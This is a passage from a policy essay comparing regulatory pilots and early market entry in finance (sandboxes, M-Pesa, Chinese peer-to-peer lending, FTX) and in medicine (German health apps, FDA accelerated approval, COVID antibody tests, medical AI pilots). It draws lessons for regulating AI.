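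What the regulator counts as scale also matters. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that for AI, scale could be the computing used to train a model or how widely people use it. Limiting the number of users does little if the danger comes from what a single user, or the developer itself, can do with the model.

The other important assumption is that the regulator can enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo model the limit as an infinite penalty for exceeding it, so nobody ever does. They leave open how a real authority would monitor and enforce it. Suppose a country holds its own developers to a 5% pilot while a foreign rival releases the same technology in full. If the harm crosses the border and the benefits do not, the country suffers the whole harm and gets only 5% of the benefits in the first period. Its pilot is again worth −2.55, compared with 6 without a limit. The loss is smaller if its people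 can use the rival's product, or if the country's restraint persuades the rival to slow down too.

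## What happened in finance when new products were tried out or let loose?

Economists who recommend small trials assume that a trial reveals harm before the product spreads. Financial regulators have run such trials, called regulatory sandboxes, since 2016. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reports that there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries by 2021. But researchers have mostly measured how much money the start-ups in them raised. The better evidence about harm comes from products that spread outside sandboxes, such as mobile money in Kenya, online lending in China and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

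### How the British sandbox works

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, opened the first sandbox to applicants in June 2016. A firm applies with a description of its product and a plan for testing it on real customers. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff take two to three weeks to decide whether the application deserves a full assessment, and a panel of senior officials then takes eight to 12 weeks to accept or reject it. Firms cannot appeal. An accepted firm gets a case officer and has about four weeks to prepare the test.

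The FCA's sandbox is a permission-first scheme in which the first permission is narrow. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* states that the scheme is not an exemption, so a firm whose product counts as a regulated activity still needs authorisation or registration. The FCA restricts that authorisation to the agreed test, which usually lasts about six months. The firm then has three months to report its results, and must apply again to have the restrictions lifted.

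American regulatory sandboxes can be looser. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) describes sandboxes as schemes that free firms from the legal risk of certain regulations, and reports that at least ten states have one.

The British scheme has become harder to enter. The FCA accepted 50 of 146 applications in the first two rounds, or 34%. By the end of 2023 the overall rate was 27%, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, and in 2025/26 it was 10% of 142 applications. The FCA's *Theme 4* reports that the most common reasons for refusal that year were that the firm did not need the FCA's support (59%) and that its product was not a genuine innovation (58%). The FCA also considers possible harm to consumers and requires safeguards, but a low acceptance rate is not evidence that it is keeping dangerous products out.

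The FCA's first review of the scheme, in 2017, was favourable. Pinsent Masons' *Participation in the regulatory sandbox helps fintechs attract investment, says FCA* reported that about 90% of the firms in the first round were heading for a wider launch, and that about a third had significantly changed their business model because of what they learned. The second figure suggests that the trials taught firms something, but it does not separate changes that protected customers from changes that improved sales.

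### Did it help the firms?

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study, found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox and were 50% more likely to raise any. It also found that the sandbox improved firms' survival rates and increased patenting.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, explains the funding results in detail. It uses records of investment deals between early 2014 and mid-2019 from PitchBook, a commercial database. The FCA had admitted 118 firms to its sandbox by then, and 56 of them had usable data and were not part of a large company such as HSBC.

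The FCA tries to pick promising firms, so simply comparing them with other start-ups would be misleading. Because firms entered in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019, Cornelli and colleagues could compare those that had already entered with those that would enter later. As a check, they also compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and a few other respects. They found an increase of about 15% with both methods, or roughly $700,000 on an average deal of $4.7 million. The team reported on VoxEU that the chance of raising money in a given quarter rose from 6.1% to 9.2%.

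The 15% figure is harder to interpret than the change in probability. These firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters. To include those quarters, the main regression uses the logarithm of one plus the amount raised, so its result depends partly on whether the amount is measured in dollars or millions of dollars. Cornelli and colleagues report that their findings hold under methods designed for data with many zeros, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

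The gain peaked in the third quarter after entry and disappeared after about two years. It was larger for small and young firms, and smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law. New and foreign investors also became more common. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that admission reassures investors who know little about a firm, and that case officers reduce firms' cost of understanding the rules.

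Hellmann and colleagues looked for the same gain and did not find it. They matched each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up founded in the same year and industry. The sandbox firms had 22 employees on average, against 11 for the others, and were 4.6 percentage points more likely to raise money in a given quarter. But entering the sandbox made no significant difference to their size or fundraising. This suggests that the sandbox mostly attracts or selects better firms and does little to improve them.

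The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hellmann and colleagues, with only 38 sandbox firms in their main fundraising comparison, estimated that the chance of raising money fell by 1.4 percentage points after entry. Their margin of error was about seven points either way, so the 3.1-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found is well within it. Hellmann and colleagues also followed firms for up to three years after entry, which would dilute a gain that lasts two years. Looking only at sandbox firms, they found weak signs that firms took on more staff after entering.

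Selection could still explain part of the gain in the first study. A firm might apply to the sandbox just when it is ready to look for investors, and so would have raised more money anyway. Cornelli and colleagues found no unusual rise in funding before entry, which is some evidence against this, but a database of deals does not record firms' plans.

Hellmann and colleagues also found that the sandbox may help firms that never enter it. For each additional sandbox firm in an industry, about 9% more start-ups outside the sandbox were founded two quarters later, and about 4% more raised money a year later. They call this evidence strong, which seems too strong a word, since only three of their 18 estimates were statistically significant, one of them only weakly. One possible reason for the spillovers is imitation. The first regulated crowdfunding platform in Britain persuaded the FCA to let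 investors certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method. But if the quizzes protect investors badly, every platform that copies them has the same fault.

### Did it protect customers?

Neither study measured the effects on consumers or financial stability. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to evaluate them. Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) reviewed a decade of experience and found that the evidence still concerned funding and patents. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) also notes that there is little research on whether sandboxes work.

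Work on other countries has not filled the gap. In *Fintech Pilot Programs and Digital Innovation*, Yu and Cho (2025) studied Chinese pilot programmes, which may differ a good deal from the British sandbox. They used 26,746 yearly observations of listed companies but measured innovation by counting digital keywords in annual reports. An older study by Goo and Heo, which Allen also discusses, looked at venture capital. The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* has a chapter on how firms are improving outcomes for consumers, but the FCA was assessing its own programme.

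No independent study seems to have compared losses or complaints among customers of sandbox firms with those among customers of similar firms outside the sandbox. The evidence for sandboxes is therefore about funding rather than safety. A six-month trial with few customers and agreed safeguards probably does little damage, but it is not known whether such a trial helps a regulator prevent damage later.

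The closest thing to a study of harm is Sarro's *Sandbox Fictions* (2025), which examines how Canadian securities regulators handled cryptocurrency trading platforms. According to Allen's summary, regulators kept using the special sandbox rules long after the platforms had nominally left the sandbox. They tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional finance, or after customers had suffered enough harm to attract public attention. This is a case study of one troubled industry, but it gives reason not to assume that a pilot will reveal harm just because a regulator is watching.

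Allen gives a reason to expect such failures. Firms volunteer for a sandbox, so regulators learn nothing from it about firms that already comply with the law or firms that insist it does not apply to them. The latter may well be more dangerous. A regulator that has picked a firm also has a stake in its success, which could make officials slow to criticise it or share bad news with other agencies. Even *The Sandbox Paradox*, from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, warns of favouritism, though it argues that open entry rules and other changes can reduce the problem.

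Running a sandbox also takes substantial resources. Allen cites a 2019 report for the United Nations in which almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated what they would need. The report found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live trial, for example through an office that advises start-ups. Cross-border trials have gone worse. Thirty-eight firms applied to test products in several countries at once through a network of regulators. Nine passed the assessment, two reached live testing, and there was no second round.

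Allen uses this record to argue against AI sandboxes, which the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to set up or join by August 2026. Her claim that generative AI may not be of much use to the public has dated quickly, but her objection that nobody has measured the effect on customers does not depend on that claim.

### M-Pesa: permission by letter

Safaricom, Kenya's largest mobile phone company, launched M-Pesa in March 2007. A customer pays cash to a local shop and sends the credit by phone to someone else, who can collect cash from another shop. Safaricom was not a bank, and Kenya had no law for payments of this kind. The Central Bank of Kenya studied the design and sent Safaricom a letter of no objection rather than insist on a banking licence.

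Kenya's central bank reviewed M-Pesa before its launch, after a pilot with a few hundred users, although people often cite it as a success for deploying first. The bank let the launch go ahead without waiting for Parliament to write a law. It also obtained protections that made mistakes easier to repair. Safaricom had to keep customers' money in a trust account at a commercial bank and could not lend or spend it. A customer could hold at most 50,000 shillings, then about $700.

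If Safaricom had failed, the money should still have been in the trust account, and nobody could have lost more than the limit. Safaricom bore most of the cost of this protection because it could not use the deposits to finance its business. The protection was incomplete because it was unclear whether deposit insurance would have covered individual users if the bank holding the trust account had failed.

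About nine million people had signed up for M-Pesa by early 2010. Parliament passed the National Payment System Act in 2011, and detailed regulations followed in 2014, seven years after the launch. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in *Science* in 2016 that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of poverty. If the central bank had waited for the law, many of them would have stayed poor for several more years, so the estimate is an unusually clear measure of the harm a false refusal can do.

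The limits on M-Pesa did not cover what other companies built on it. Phone apps began offering quick loans that customers received and repaid through mobile money. Non-bank lenders were outside the central bank's supervision until a law of December 2021. By then, borrowers were complaining of very high charges and of lenders who shamed them by calling their friends and relatives.

### Chinese peer-to-peer lending: rules after the boom

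Peer-to-peer lending websites match savers with borrowers. The first Chinese one opened in 2007, and the government had no specific rules for the industry for about eight years. Some platforms gave credit to small businesses and households that banks had turned away. Many promised fixed returns, pooled savers' money or lent it to their own owners, which made them more like banks, but without a bank's reserves or supervision.

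Ezubao, one of China's largest lending platforms, collapsed in December 2015. Chinese authorities said it had taken more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.6 billion, from some 900,000 people, largely by advertising investments that did not exist. The government issued general guidelines in 2015 and binding rules in August 2016. The rules barred platforms from pooling money or guaranteeing returns, and capped each person's borrowing at 200,000 yuan per platform.

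By then there were thousands of platforms, and many could not survive under the new rules. In the summer of 2018 savers rushed to withdraw their money, and hundreds of platforms failed. Some borrowers stopped repaying, hoping their platform would collapse before it could collect the debt. Liu Fushou, an official at the banking regulator, said in November 2020 that the number of working platforms had fallen from a peak of about 5,000 to zero.

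Recovery was slow, and savers bore most of the losses. Guo Shuqing, the head of the regulator, said in August 2020 that platforms still owed more than 800 billion yuan, about $115 billion. Police and courts could seize a failed platform's remaining assets, but there was often little left, and the government did not cover the shortfall.

Fraud and bad loans caused much of this damage, but late regulation probably added to it. A platform that depends on new savers to pay old ones would go bankrupt if it complied with a ban on pooling. By the time the authorities acted, they had to choose between letting such platforms grow and setting off a run. They eventually closed the whole industry, including any sound platforms. A regulator that wants to let a product spread first therefore needs to consider how it would tighten the rules once many people depend on the product.

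### FTX: the same company under two sets of rules

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run from the Bahamas, went bankrupt on November 11, 2022. It had let a trading firm with the same founder use customer deposits, and about $8 billion of the customers' money was missing.

Japanese customers were better protected. Japan requires exchanges to register with its Financial Services Agency, hold customers' cash in trust and keep customers' cryptocurrency separate from their own, with at least 95% of it offline. FTX had entered Japan earlier that year by buying a registered exchange. On November 10, the day before the bankruptcy, the agency ordered the Japanese unit to suspend business and keep its assets in Japan.

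Customers of FTX Japan could withdraw their money and coins from February 21, 2023, a little over three months after FTX's collapse. Customers of the international exchange waited until February 18, 2025, when those with claims of up to $50,000 received the first payments. Those with larger claims began receiving instalments that May.

The bankruptcy court valued FTX customers' coins at prices from November 2022, when the market had crashed. The smaller claimants received about 119% of what the court said FTX owed them. A customer who had held one bitcoin got about $20,000 at a time when buying one cost about $95,000, whereas a Japanese customer got the bitcoin back.

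Financial history rarely offers anything closer to a controlled comparison than this, since both groups trusted the same parent company. The Japanese customers' main protection was the separation of their assets, backed by an agency that acted quickly. A licence alone did not make the difference, because FTX's Bahamian unit was also registered with its local regulator. The separation rule worked even though Japanese officials had not discovered the fraud when they approved the business, because they only needed to know whether the customers' assets were where they should be.

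Japan had written such rules in response to earlier disasters. The Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox lost hundreds of thousands of its customers' bitcoins and went bankrupt in 2014, and its creditors waited until 2024 for their main repayments. Hackers took about $530 million in cryptocurrency from another exchange, Coincheck, in 2018. Lawmakers tightened the rules after each case, so FTX Japan's customers owed some of their protection to earlier customers' losses.

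### Which of these protections would work for AI?

Money is unusually easy to protect because a regulator can limit the loss before a trial begins. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Arizona Becomes First State to Establish FinTech Sandbox* (2018) reported that the state normally allowed a firm 10,000 customers and capped lending at $50,000 for each, so the firm could lend at most $500 million. A regulator could ask in advance whether anyone could cover losses on that scale. Banks also face rules that tighten automatically as they get into trouble, which work because a bank's capital is fairly easy to measure.

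Some harms from AI are similar. If an AI agent makes a bad purchase or pays the wrong person, a spending limit caps the loss and the developer can refund it. A developer could set money aside, as Safaricom did with its customers' deposits, so that such claims would be paid even if the developer went bankrupt. For such products, the Kenyan approach of quick permission with strict limits looks better than a long approval process or no rules.

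Caps of this kind do little against a single dangerous user. A court can award people money, but it can't restore their privacy or health the way FTX Japan returned bitcoins. The closest equivalent to Japan's rule would be a requirement, such as limiting a model to hosted access, that keeps repair possible whether or not anyone has found a fault. Even then, switching the model off would not recover a dangerous design or a stolen file that a user had already copied.

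## What happened in medicine when products were let in early?

Medical regulators have kept better records than financial regulators of what happened to products they admitted on incomplete evidence. When a regulator sets a deadline for the missing evidence, researchers can count how many products met it. The most complete counts cover German health apps and American cancer drugs. In both cases, a little more than half of the products admitted early later won full approval, and about a fifth to a quarter left the market. The rest were still waiting for a decision when the researchers counted.

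### Apps on prescription in Germany

Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe health apps that public insurers pay for. A typical app teaches exercises for back pain or offers a course of therapy for depression. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) has up to three months to check an application. If the manufacturer has already proved a benefit, the app gets a permanent listing. A low-risk app with only preliminary evidence can get a provisional listing, and its manufacturer then has 12 months, or 24 at most, to supply the proof. For apps in a higher risk class, the manufacturer must prove a benefit before the app is listed.

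Provisional listing is still a permission-first scheme, and many applications fail. According to BfArM's *What is a Digital Health Application (DiGA)?*, manufacturers had filed 240 applications by December 2025, 186 of them for provisional listing. Of the 240, the agency had accepted 73 and refused 28, applicants had withdrawn 127 during the assessment, and 12 were pending.

GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of public health insurers, counted 60 apps that had been listed provisionally by the end of 2025. Of these, 34 later became permanent listings, 16 lost their listing and 10 were still provisional. One in five of the 34 stayed listed only with restrictions on its original scope.

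The manufacturers' association uses the same figures as evidence of success. Meskendahl and Bachmann (2026) point out in *DiGA-Report 2025* that nearly 70% of the apps that finished their trial became permanent. They also describe the trial as lasting one year, as the law intended, but trials took 20 months on average. Only four of the 34 successful apps finished within 12 months, and half of the 34 took 24 months or longer.

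It is also uncertain how many of the 34 help patients. Sippli, Deckert and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany*, reviewed all 23 approval studies that manufacturers had published by March 2024. Every study reported a significant benefit of medium or large size. But most compared app users with people on a waiting list for the app, so participants knew which group they were in, and many rated their own symptoms. Sippli and colleagues found a high risk of bias in how 21 of the studies measured outcomes, and a risk from missing data in 15. The average dropout rate was 22% in the app groups and 12% in the comparison groups.

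*Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)* (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in the literature. BfArM's president, Karl Broich, partly accepts the criticism. In a foreword to the manufacturers' report, he notes that permanently listed apps have consistently had randomised trials behind them, but he wants better evidence and longer follow-up. The 34 apps met the agency's standard, but because of these weaknesses, that is less evidence of benefit than it sounds.

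The removals are ambiguous too. GKV-Spitzenverband writes that all 16 apps failed to prove a benefit. Sippli and colleagues give the reasons for the first 11: six had no evidence of benefit, one had a study that could not be completed, and four were removed at the manufacturer's request. A manufacturer might make that request because its study was going badly or because the app was losing money.

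### What did the failed apps cost?

Public insurers had spent about €400 million on prescribed apps by the end of 2025. About €7.5 million went to the 16 removed apps during their first year, and insurers have no legal right to reclaim it. Two of those apps, one for knee injuries and one for migraine, account for half of the €7.5 million. Less than 2% of spending seems a modest price for finding out which apps work, but it was not the whole cost.

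From the 13th month, the manufacturer of a removed app normally has to pay back what it received. This should protect insurers when a trial runs long, but nine manufacturers had declared insolvency by the end of 2025, and insurers may lose more than €25 million they are owed for removed apps. This is a small example of the problem Shavell described, in which a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes.

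The longest case concerned sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine. BfArM listed it provisionally in October 2022 and removed it 24 months later because the agency saw no proof of benefit. The manufacturer sued, and a judge ordered the agency to relist the app while the case continued. Insurers kept paying €690 per prescription, three times the average negotiated price. The manufacturer entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, and a higher court's decision allowed the agency to remove the app in January 2026. More than €10 million in possible refunds is at stake. Insurers were exposed for the first two years because the app was let in early, and for the last 15 months because removing it was slow.

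Insurers complain most about prices. A manufacturer may set the price for the first year, and the average is now €544, compared with €227 after negotiation. GKV-Spitzenverband estimates that insurers paid €56 million more in those first years than they would have at negotiated prices. Insurers later advanced another €63 million, which the manufacturers are supposed to repay.

Most of the first-year overpayment has little to do with letting apps in early, because manufacturers can also set their own first-year prices for apps that had proof from the start. The 14 apps in this group cost €564 on average before negotiation and €228 afterwards, almost the same as the apps that proved a benefit later. Germany could therefore apply negotiated prices from the first day and still keep provisional listing. The insurers want to end both the free pricing and the provisional listing. AOK-Bundesverband,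 which represents one large group of them, repeated this demand in August in *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026). BVMed, the medical technology association, calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and wants to discuss whether some requirements on manufacturers are opaque or too high.

Some manufacturers also advertised "clinically confirmed" effectiveness while their apps were still on trial, according to GKV-Spitzenverband. Such advertising can make a provisional label less useful, because patients may not notice that the app is still being tested.

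The benefits of early entry are much harder to find in this debate than the costs. Patients had activated 1.6 million prescriptions by the end of 2025, but activations don't measure improvements in health. Estimating the benefits would require knowing how much patients gained from having the 34 successful apps about 20 months sooner, and how many of those apps would never have reached the market without the income from provisional listing. Neither side seems to have an estimate.

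### Cancer drugs approved on early signs

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 for drugs against serious diseases. It lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs, this sign is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or better. One drug can have several approvals, one for each disease or group of patients, and the FDA can end one while the drug stays on sale for other uses.

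The evidence behind early approvals is thin. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, studied the 133 approvals between 1992 and 2022 that the FDA had later confirmed or ended. The typical trial behind them had 130 patients, and two thirds of the trials had no comparison group. By Montazerhodjat and Lo's reasoning, such limited evidence can still be acceptable for patients with no good treatment.

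The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024) described a separate study by Ian Liu and colleagues, which covered 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. The table shows both groups of approvals alongside the German apps. The two American groups overlap, and the figures for the smaller one come from rounded percentages.

| | German apps, 2020–2025 | US cancer approvals, 1992–2022 | US cancer approvals, 2013–2017 |
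|---|---|---|---|
| Let in early | 60 | 167 | 46 |
| Later got full approval | 34 (57%) | 102 (61%) | 29 (63%) |
| Removed or withdrawn | 16 (27%) | 31 (19%) | 10 (22%) |
| Still undecided | 10 (17%) | 34 (20%) | 7 (15%) |
| Counted by | GKV-Spitzenverband | Tibau and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |

Full approval did not always mean that patients had been shown to benefit. Of the 46 approvals, 63% became permanent, but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. One reason is that confirmatory trials often measure a substitute, such as how long a tumour takes to grow again, instead of survival or quality of life. A critic of early approval could therefore point out that more than half of these approvals had not shown a clinical benefit, while a defender could reply that the FDA ended fewer than a quarter of them.

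Tibau and colleagues also asked whether the failures were predictable. They rated the early trials on a European scale of clinical benefit and found that two thirds scored low. Approvals based on low-scoring trials had more than four times the odds of being withdrawn. Approvals of drugs aimed at a specific genetic feature of the tumour did better. This suggests that a regulator could reserve early entry for the promising drugs and ask for more proof from the rest, although this rule would have denied early entry to some drugs that later turned out well.

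### Slow trials and slow withdrawals

A drug that doesn't work can stay on sale for years because the first negative result comes late or because the approval takes a long time to end afterward. Catherine Hwang and colleagues measured both delays for four cancer approvals that later ended. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) reports that the first negative result appeared 12 to 113 months after approval, and that the approval then took another one to 47 months to end.

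Only the second period is strictly slow exit, because the regulator has nothing to act on until the trial's results are available. Patients' use of the drugs suggests that the first period matters more. Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, studied three drugs whose approvals for certain cancers ended after negative trials. While the approvals lasted, more than a quarter of patients with those cancers received one of the drugs instead of standard care, according to RAPS's *Study*, a news report from a professional society for regulatory staff. ESMO, the European Society for Medical Oncology, reports that patients started the drugs more often before the negative result than between that result and the withdrawal. Withdrawing the drugs as soon as the result came in would therefore have been too late for most of these patients.

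The trials did not show that the drugs were better than standard treatment, but that does not mean these patients fared worse on them. Still, the drugs cost money and exposed patients to the risk of new side effects for no proven benefit.

Unlike the small pilots that economists recommend, neither the German nor the American scheme limits how many people may use a product while the proof is missing. A cap would have exposed fewer people, but capping a cancer drug means turning away dying patients who want it, which is much harder to defend than capping the number of users of a payments app.

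Starting the confirmatory trial early is a less painful remedy. A quarter of the 133 approvals had no such trial under way when the FDA granted them. Among approvals that later ended, those granted without a trial under way typically lasted 7.3 years, compared with 3.8 years for the others. The groups are small, and Tibau and colleagues found no reliable link between having a trial under way and the chance of withdrawal after they corrected for testing many factors. But a trial that starts later very likely finishes later too.

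Companies may also have less reason to finish trials quickly once they can sell the drug. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of the 102 approvals that became permanent, found that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete their trials soonest. Companies might work faster when they expect good results, although a large benefit is also quicker to detect. Either way, a late trial warns doctors that the drug may be less beneficial.

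The time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years, according to HealthDay's *AACR*, a news report on Liu's study. Part of this fall could be an artifact, because recent approvals can count as withdrawn only if they were withdrawn quickly. But the FDA has clearly become more active, since 24 of the 31 withdrawals that Tibau and colleagues counted took place in the last five years of their study. At the end of 2022, Congress also let the agency require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and simplified the withdrawal procedure.

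The case of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows why Congress thought the withdrawal procedure needed improvement. The FDA gave Makena accelerated approval in 2011, but a large trial in 2019 found that it did not help. The agency proposed to withdraw it in 2020. Although the FDA had the legal power to do so, the company contested the decision, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023, four years after the trial.

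### Seven weeks of unreviewed antibody tests

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA made both kinds of error with tests. It first required laboratories to get emergency authorisation before using tests for the virus itself. The government's own test was faulty, and many laboratories that could have offered others had to wait. On February 29, 2020, the agency began letting qualified laboratories use a test while their application was pending. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) traces how the agency kept changing its rules between January and May 2020 to meet the need for testing.

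The FDA set even looser rules for antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection. From March 16, a company could sell one without FDA review if it had done its own checks on the test, notified the agency and labelled the product as unreviewed. This resembled American drug law before 1962, but without the waiting period in which officials could object. The number of these tests on the market rose from 37 at the end of March to about 164 a month later, according to MD+DI, a trade publication.

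Some of them worked badly, and many companies broke even the light rules that remained, for instance by making false claims about their tests. In early May the FDA again required companies to apply for authorisation. Shah and Shuren's *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* explained the change as part of a continuing effort to balance risks and benefits. MedTech Dive reports that the agency eventually removed 225 tests from the list on its website, sent 15 warning letters and put import alerts on 88 companies.

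Independent testing showed that the products varied widely in accuracy. In *Evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 serology assays reveals a range of test performance*, Whitman and colleagues (2020) tried a dozen antibody tests on blood taken before the pandemic, which could not contain antibodies to the new virus. The best test gave no false positives, while the worst gave them for about 16% of the samples.

When few people have had a disease, most positive results from an antibody test with a 16% false-positive rate can be wrong. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have been infected and the test detects 90% of them. It correctly identifies 45 people but also gives false positives for about 150 of the other 950, so about three out of four positive results are wrong. At the time, employers and governments were discussing whether people with antibodies could safely return to work.

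The FDA also worked with the National Cancer Institute to check the tests. RAPS notes that the federal government had never before tested products itself to inform authorisations. The results also showed problems with a test that the FDA had reviewed. The agency authorised Chembio's antibody test in April and revoked the authorisation in June because the institute's evaluation and the company's own data showed too many false results. A review that relies on the applicant's figures can let through the same faults as no review, though in this case the FDA reversed its decision after only about nine weeks.

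Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the officials in charge, later called the March policy flawed and wrote that, with hindsight, they "would not have permitted serology tests to be marketed without FDA review". They acknowledged that other factors may also have helped bring the bad tests to market. This was a failure of early entry. The agency reversed its policy within seven weeks, but it could not take back results that people had already acted on, and no one knows how many infections followed.

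FDA staff who ran the programme suggested that the government set up the capacity to evaluate tests independently before the next outbreak, so that checking would take less time. The idea is plausible, but nobody will know whether it works until it is used in another outbreak.

### Pilots for medical AI

Regulators have also run pilots for medical software and AI, which so far have produced many lessons and almost no measured outcomes.

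The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot, announced in 2017, tested judging the company instead of the product. A firm that showed good practice in areas like patient safety and cybersecurity would face a lighter review of each new software product, or perhaps none for low-risk ones, and would share data on how its products performed after launch. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily.

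The agency ended the pilot in September 2022. In its final report, it said that too few products had been suitable for testing the approach, and that it could not run such a scheme properly without new powers from Congress. Three senators had already questioned the pilot's legal basis in 2018. The pilot therefore did not show whether certified companies make safer software, but it did show that existing law may prevent a regulator from testing a new regime.

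Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, opened its AI Airlock in 2024. The first group of products included a Philips system that drafts the summary of a radiology report, a tool from Automedica that uses medical guidelines to answer clinicians' questions, and software from Newton's Tree that monitors another AI for a decline in performance. Companies and officials worked through problems such as how to detect invented text and how to explain a prediction to a doctor. Taking part did not give a company permission to sell its product.

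The MHRA's reports on this first phase, published in 2025, are useful on those problems. They do not compare patients treated with and without the products, and the scheme was not designed to do so. Regulators may learn a good deal from it, as with the British financial sandbox, but the claim that it improves safety is still only its organisers' opinion.

Utah went further in January 2026, when it allowed an AI system from a company called Doctronic to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines without a doctor deciding each case. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may act alone. Doctronic itself reported that its AI agreed with physicians on treatment in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases before the pilot, but agreement with a doctor is only a rough measure of whether the patient got better.

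In October Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

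If the AI makes a serious mistake with 3% of patients, there is a 95% chance that at least one mistake turns up among the first 100. If it makes one with 0.6% of patients, it takes 500 patients to have the same chance of seeing one. A mistake that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably go undetected in both stages, and a weekly sample would be slow to find it. This seems acceptable for acne creams because the short list limits how bad a mistake can be, but the same stages would be far too weak for a product that could kill one user in 10,000.

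The pilot is only two months old, so there are few results yet. Its design is better than most because it sets the conditions for each stage in advance. However, supervision loosens once enough patients have gone through the pilot, and the design would be better if it also required a low enough error rate.

### What does proof in advance buy?

Coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a blocked artery, offer a rare chance to compare early entry with what happens when a regulator demands more proof. In the period that economists have studied, manufacturers selling a stent in Europe had to show that it was safe and performed as intended. To sell it in the United States, they also had to run large clinical trials to show that it helped patients. European doctors therefore had more stents to choose from and got new ones sooner.

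Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, used this difference to estimate how much testing is worth doing. After a stent launched in Europe, doctors' use of it changed as one would expect if they were still learning how good it was. There was much less sign of this in the United States, because doctors had already learned it from the trials.

They then built a model in which more testing makes doctors better informed but delays new stents and discourages some manufacturers from entering the market. In the model, American rules were close to the best balance between these effects, and Europe would have gained from more testing before sale. Better monitoring after sale could have improved matters further.

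This is some of the best evidence for requiring proof in advance, because it includes the harm from delay as well as the benefit of safety. But it covers only one product, used by specialists who repeat the same procedure many times and can compare results. It also depends on how well doctors' choices reflect quality. The best balance between safety and delay could be very different for a technology that has a wider range of uses or goes out of date within months.

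Devices approved first in Europe also had worse safety records. Thomas Hwang and colleagues (2016), in the *BMJ*, followed new heart, brain and orthopaedic devices that reached the European market between 2005 and 2010. Regulators or manufacturers later issued a safety alert or recall for 27% of those approved first in Europe, against 14% of those approved first in the United States. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the rate for devices approved first in Europe was nearly three times as high. Companies may have taken riskier devices to Europe first, so the rules may not explain all of the gap.

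The United States often requires little clinical evidence for medical AI. Manufacturers get most AI devices onto the market by showing that they are similar enough to a product already on sale, which usually does not require a trial on patients. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) examined 521 authorisations and found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%) and randomised trials for only 22.

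*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports 182 recalls among the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. The recalls involved 60 devices and were most often due to errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of them came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials.

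A recall here can be a software update that takes an afternoon, so the 182 recalls did not necessarily all involve dangerous products. Listed companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Investors may have pressed them to launch early, or more hospitals may use their products and report faults. Most of the recalled devices lack clinical trials, which is unsurprising because so many AI devices do.

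The timing of the recalls is more informative. A trial lasting a few months might well have found a fault that appeared within months of launch, so these early recalls look like failures of early entry. The devices were also recalled fairly quickly, at least when somebody noticed the fault. If a device missed tumours slightly more often than a radiologist, it could stay in use for years without a recall, because no single patient's case would show that anything was wrong.

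## Which harms from capable models cannot be undone, and which regime stops them?

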